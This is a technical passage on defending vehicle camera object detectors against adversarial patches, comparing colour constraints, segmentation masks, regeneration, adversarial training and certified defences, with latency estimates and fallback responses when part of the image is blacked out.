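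A patch designed only to blind the segmenter may still be vivid enough for the colour rule to remove, because nothing in that attack pushes it towards fewer or duller colours. An attacker who knows about both defences has to blind the segmenter with muted colours, which leaves fewer patterns to choose from. It is unclear without a test how much this weakens the attack. A muted patch made the 2022 constraints considerably less effective, and a segmenter trained mostly on vivid patches might be easier to blind with a grey one.

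### Joining two masks

The simplest combination removes a pixel if either defence flags it. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of flagged pixels, the number removed is

$$|A\cup B|=|A|+|B|-|A\cap B|$$

Suppose a patch covers 10,000 pixels. The segmenter and the colour rule each find part of it, with 3,500 pixels in common. Their mistakes on the surrounding scene do not overlap.

| Pixels removed | On the patch | On the scene |
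|---|---|---|
| Segmenter only | 6,000 | 200 |
| Colour rule only | 5,000 | 300 |
| Flagged by either | 7,500 | 500 |
| Flagged by both | 3,500 | 0 |

Removing everything that either defence flags raises coverage of the patch from 60% to 75%, but the two defences' mistakes don't overlap, so they add up in full. The 2022 constraints showed the same pattern, as the areas they flagged overlapped heavily on patches and hardly at all on natural scenery. Requiring both defences to agree would avoid all the mistakes in this example, but would leave nearly two-thirds of the patch in the image. It would also let an attacker succeed by evading either defence.

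Joining the masks before SAC's completion step can bring a larger benefit. The segmenter's mask alone differs from the true patch on 4,000 + 200 pixels, a share of 0.42, while the joined mask differs on 2,500 + 500, a share of 0.30. If the limit is 0.35, completion is guaranteed to remove the whole patch only when it starts from the joined mask.

This only works with a colour rule that rarely flags natural pixels, because the Hamming distance counts mistakes anywhere in the image. The hue and saturation constraint changed about 8 natural pixels per test image, too few to matter. The rare-colour constraint changed about 4,800, which would use up a share of 0.48 before counting any missed patch pixels. A sensible design would keep the rare-colour constraint out of the completion step and apply its milder repair afterwards.

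Mistakes also add up over time. If the segmenter removes something real in one of every 10,000 clean frames and the colour rule does so in two, the combination does so in up to three. At 30 frames per second, that could be about once every two minutes of driving. Neighbouring frames are similar, so the mistakes would probably come in runs, with longer gaps between them. One lost frame rarely matters, but a run can hide a pedestrian long enough to delay braking.

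### Other candidates for the second defence

A colour constraint works best alongside a defence that fails on different patches. *AntiStyler* masks texture that resembles random noise, so it may miss many of the smooth or muted patches that a colour constraint also misses. However, its tests included harder cases. Its supplement describes one attack that rewards smooth, printable patches as well as low detector confidence, and another that makes patches look natural.

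PatchBlock simplifies statistically unusual chunks of an image. This criterion differs from a colour constraint, so PatchBlock might detect patches that satisfy the constraint. But it alters a fixed share of every image, so it would keep changing scenery even after a colour constraint had removed the patch.

*DisPatch* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise over a series of steps. It regenerates the image and uses the result to correct the input, whereas most patch removal methods detect a patch and then delete it. An advantage of regeneration is that it leaves no blacked-out area for the detector to handle.

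As with the inpainting in APEX, the generator might erase a real pedestrian or traffic light. The regenerated image may not be harmless either, as the attack on Defense-GAN showed. In video, random generation might also make the same object look slightly different from one frame to the next.

*PBCAT* (2025) uses adversarial training to change the detector instead of the image. Early work on adversarial training against physical attacks dealt only with patches. PBCAT is also designed to withstand adversarial textures, such as patterns covering a person's clothes, which a filter cannot black out without hiding the person.

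Adversarial training complements an input constraint well because it can still help after a patch has passed every filter. The spectral decomposition defence did much better with adversarial training, but lost some accuracy on everyday photographs. The carmaker would therefore have to repeat the clean-image tests with the constraints and the retrained detector together.

Adversarially training a detector takes much longer than training SAC's segmenter. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, ordinary adversarial training took about 32 hours per pass through COCO on ten graphics cards, or about 13 days for the ten passes they ran. The segmenter needed around three hours on one card and another eight hours on ten cards. A carmaker would have to repeat adversarial training for each new detector, but could reuse the segmenter.

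| Defence | What it changes | Main concern in a car |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | blacks out areas that a trained model marks | the 2024 adaptive attack left mAP at 6.2% |
| *AntiStyler* | masks noise-like texture | recovered only 45% to 67% of the lost mAP on Faster R-CNN |
| PatchBlock | simplifies unusual chunks | takes 0.78 seconds per image on a Jetson Orin |
| DisPatch | regenerates and corrects the image | diffusion usually needs many passes through a large model |
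| *PBCAT* | the detector's weights | long training for every new detector |

The figures come from different data and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. AdROD was tested on a simulated car approaching a stop sign. Its tests included braking, which makes them closer to the conditions a vehicle team cares about. The results are mainly relevant to when a defence should run.

### Defences with a guarantee

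A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a stated size can change a particular result. The proof covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, which adaptive testing cannot do. It holds only under its assumptions, which a larger or additional patch may violate.

*Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) shows how such a proof can work for models that label every pixel. The defence, Demasked Smoothing, masks different parts of the image in turn, fills each gap with plausible scenery and runs the model on every version. A patch has no effect on a version in which the mask covers it completely. The designers choose the masks so that a patch of the stated size can affect only a few versions.

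Suppose seven masks produce seven versions of an image, and a patch can affect at most three of them. If a pixel is labelled as road in all seven versions of the clean image, it will keep that label in at least four after the attack, so a majority vote will give the same result. If the labels differ between the clean versions, there may be no guarantee for that pixel.

Another version of the method only detects whether an attack might have changed the result. It masks a column as wide as the patch at each horizontal position in turn. An image $W$ pixels wide and a patch $W'$ pixels wide require $W-W'+1$ masks, or 701 for an 800-pixel image and a 100-pixel patch. If the model took 22.5 milliseconds per image, like the detector in the wavelet tests, running it on all 701 masked images one after another would take nearly 16 seconds, plus the time to fill in the masked columns.

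Proofs for object detectors are harder because a detector returns a varying number of boxes. Liu and colleagues describe DetectorGuard, a provable defence against hiding patches that looks for signs of an object that none of the detector's boxes cover. It raises an alert but does not find or remove the patch. A carmaker could run it beside an input constraint and treat the alert as a reason for caution.

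### Time per frame

A camera running at 30 frames per second produces a frame every 33 milliseconds. On the graphics card used in the wavelet tests, detection alone took 22.5 milliseconds, which would leave about 11 milliseconds for everything else on that card.

The 2022 constraints should be light enough to run in a vehicle. For an image of 480,000 pixels, the rare-colour constraint needs one table lookup per pixel. The hue and saturation constraint reads 81 pixels per window, or about 39 million pixel reads per frame. The frequency constraint computes 16 coefficients per window with 64 multiplications each, or about 490 million multiplications per frame. Graphics cards can perform trillions per second, though memory access and the large median filter would add time. These are rough estimates, and a vehicle team would need to time the software on its own hardware.

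The delay matters separately from the number of frames the system can process. A car can filter one frame while the detector works on the previous one, which keeps the frame rate up but makes each result arrive later. At 60 km/h, a car travels 1.7 metres during an extra 100 milliseconds of delay. PatchBlock on a Jetson Orin has both a low frame rate and a long delay, since it can process little more than one frame per second.

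A vehicle can make a slow defence practical by running it only when something looks suspicious. The AdROD tests showed that waiting for a detection to fail delays braking. A colour rule could trigger the slow defence sooner, before any detection fails.

But a patch that satisfies the colour rule would never trigger the slow defence, so the combination would catch only patches that both defences flag. The trigger therefore needs lower thresholds than the rule that removes pixels. For example, a window with 8 hue bins might start the slow defence, while it would take 11 to turn a pixel black. False alarms from the trigger use extra computing time but do not damage the image. The car should also run the slow defence on occasional frames regardless of the trigger, so that a patch with muted colours has some chance of being caught.

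### With and without depth

A team whose cars have only one camera might do better to drop the frequency constraint, which needs depth information and may add little to the hue and saturation constraint. Alternatively, the team could use the single-pass version of the wavelet defence, which limits fine detail without depth information and takes less than a millisecond per image. Either choice would need new tests against adaptive attacks.

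Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser light, so the repeated patterns that cause errors in stereo matching do not affect it in the same way. But lidar data is sparser than a camera image, and the 2022 paper set its thresholds for depth edges using complete simulated depth maps. A carmaker would have to adjust those thresholds and check that poles and distant pedestrians still produce edges.

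Depth data is also useful after the repair. If the software blacks out part of the lane ahead, the camera image no longer shows whether something is there, but the depth sensor may still show an upright surface 15 metres away. This is enough reason to slow down, even if the car can't identify the object.

### When part of the image is gone

A repair hides more of an object when the patch is larger relative to that object. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide covers about 0.85 square metres. An A4 sheet on the chest covers 7% of that area, so blacking it out leaves most of the body visible. A patterned coat one metre long covers nearly 60%. The frequency constraint and SAC's completion step can remove more than the patch itself, because both extend the mask beyond the flagged pixels.

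Removing the patch is often worthwhile even if the object behind it remains hidden. Liu and colleagues point out that a patch can affect detections far away from it in the image, because detectors use each object's surroundings to interpret it. Blacking out a patch on a parked van may restore the detection of a pedestrian across the street.

Whenever the repair removes a large area, a simple precaution is to run the detector on both the original and the repaired image and compare the results box by box.

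| Original | Repaired | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| found | found | a real object that the repair did not hide | treat as normal |
| missed | found | a patch was hiding the object | trust the repaired image |
| found | missed, outside the black area | the patch created a phantom at a distance | check earlier frames and other sensors |
| found | missed, inside the black area | a phantom in the patch, or a real object that the repair hid | treat as a possible obstacle until another sensor rules it out |

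These are only the likely explanations. A patch that passes the constraints can create a phantom in both images, and the edge of a black rectangle can create one in the repaired image. The second run also adds 22.5 milliseconds on the card mentioned above. The car needs the second run only for frames with a large repair, but a delay could matter most in those frames.

Depth data can often establish whether an object that disappears inside the black area is real. If the original image shows a pedestrian but the depth sensor detects only flat road, the pedestrian is probably a phantom. If the sensor detects a person-sized object standing clear of its surroundings, the car should brake for it. A life-size pedestrian printed on a flat board is harder to distinguish from a real one, but a board in the lane is also an obstacle.

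Earlier frames help too. If the car was tracking a cyclist before the area turned black, it can predict where the cyclist is now and keep a box there for a short time. The prediction becomes less reliable as the cyclist turns or brakes. A stop sign doesn't move, so a map or a stored detection can remain useful for much longer.

If none of these sources shows what is behind the black area, the car has to decide how cautious to be. Ignoring the area would let a hiding patch succeed by triggering the defence. Braking hard every time would make an attack even easier, because anyone could trigger the braking with a vivid, finely patterned board, without computing an adversarial patch. The response should depend on where the area is. A black rectangle on a roadside hoarding may need no action, but if it is in the car's lane, the car should slow gradually, early enough to stop comfortably if an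 object is there.
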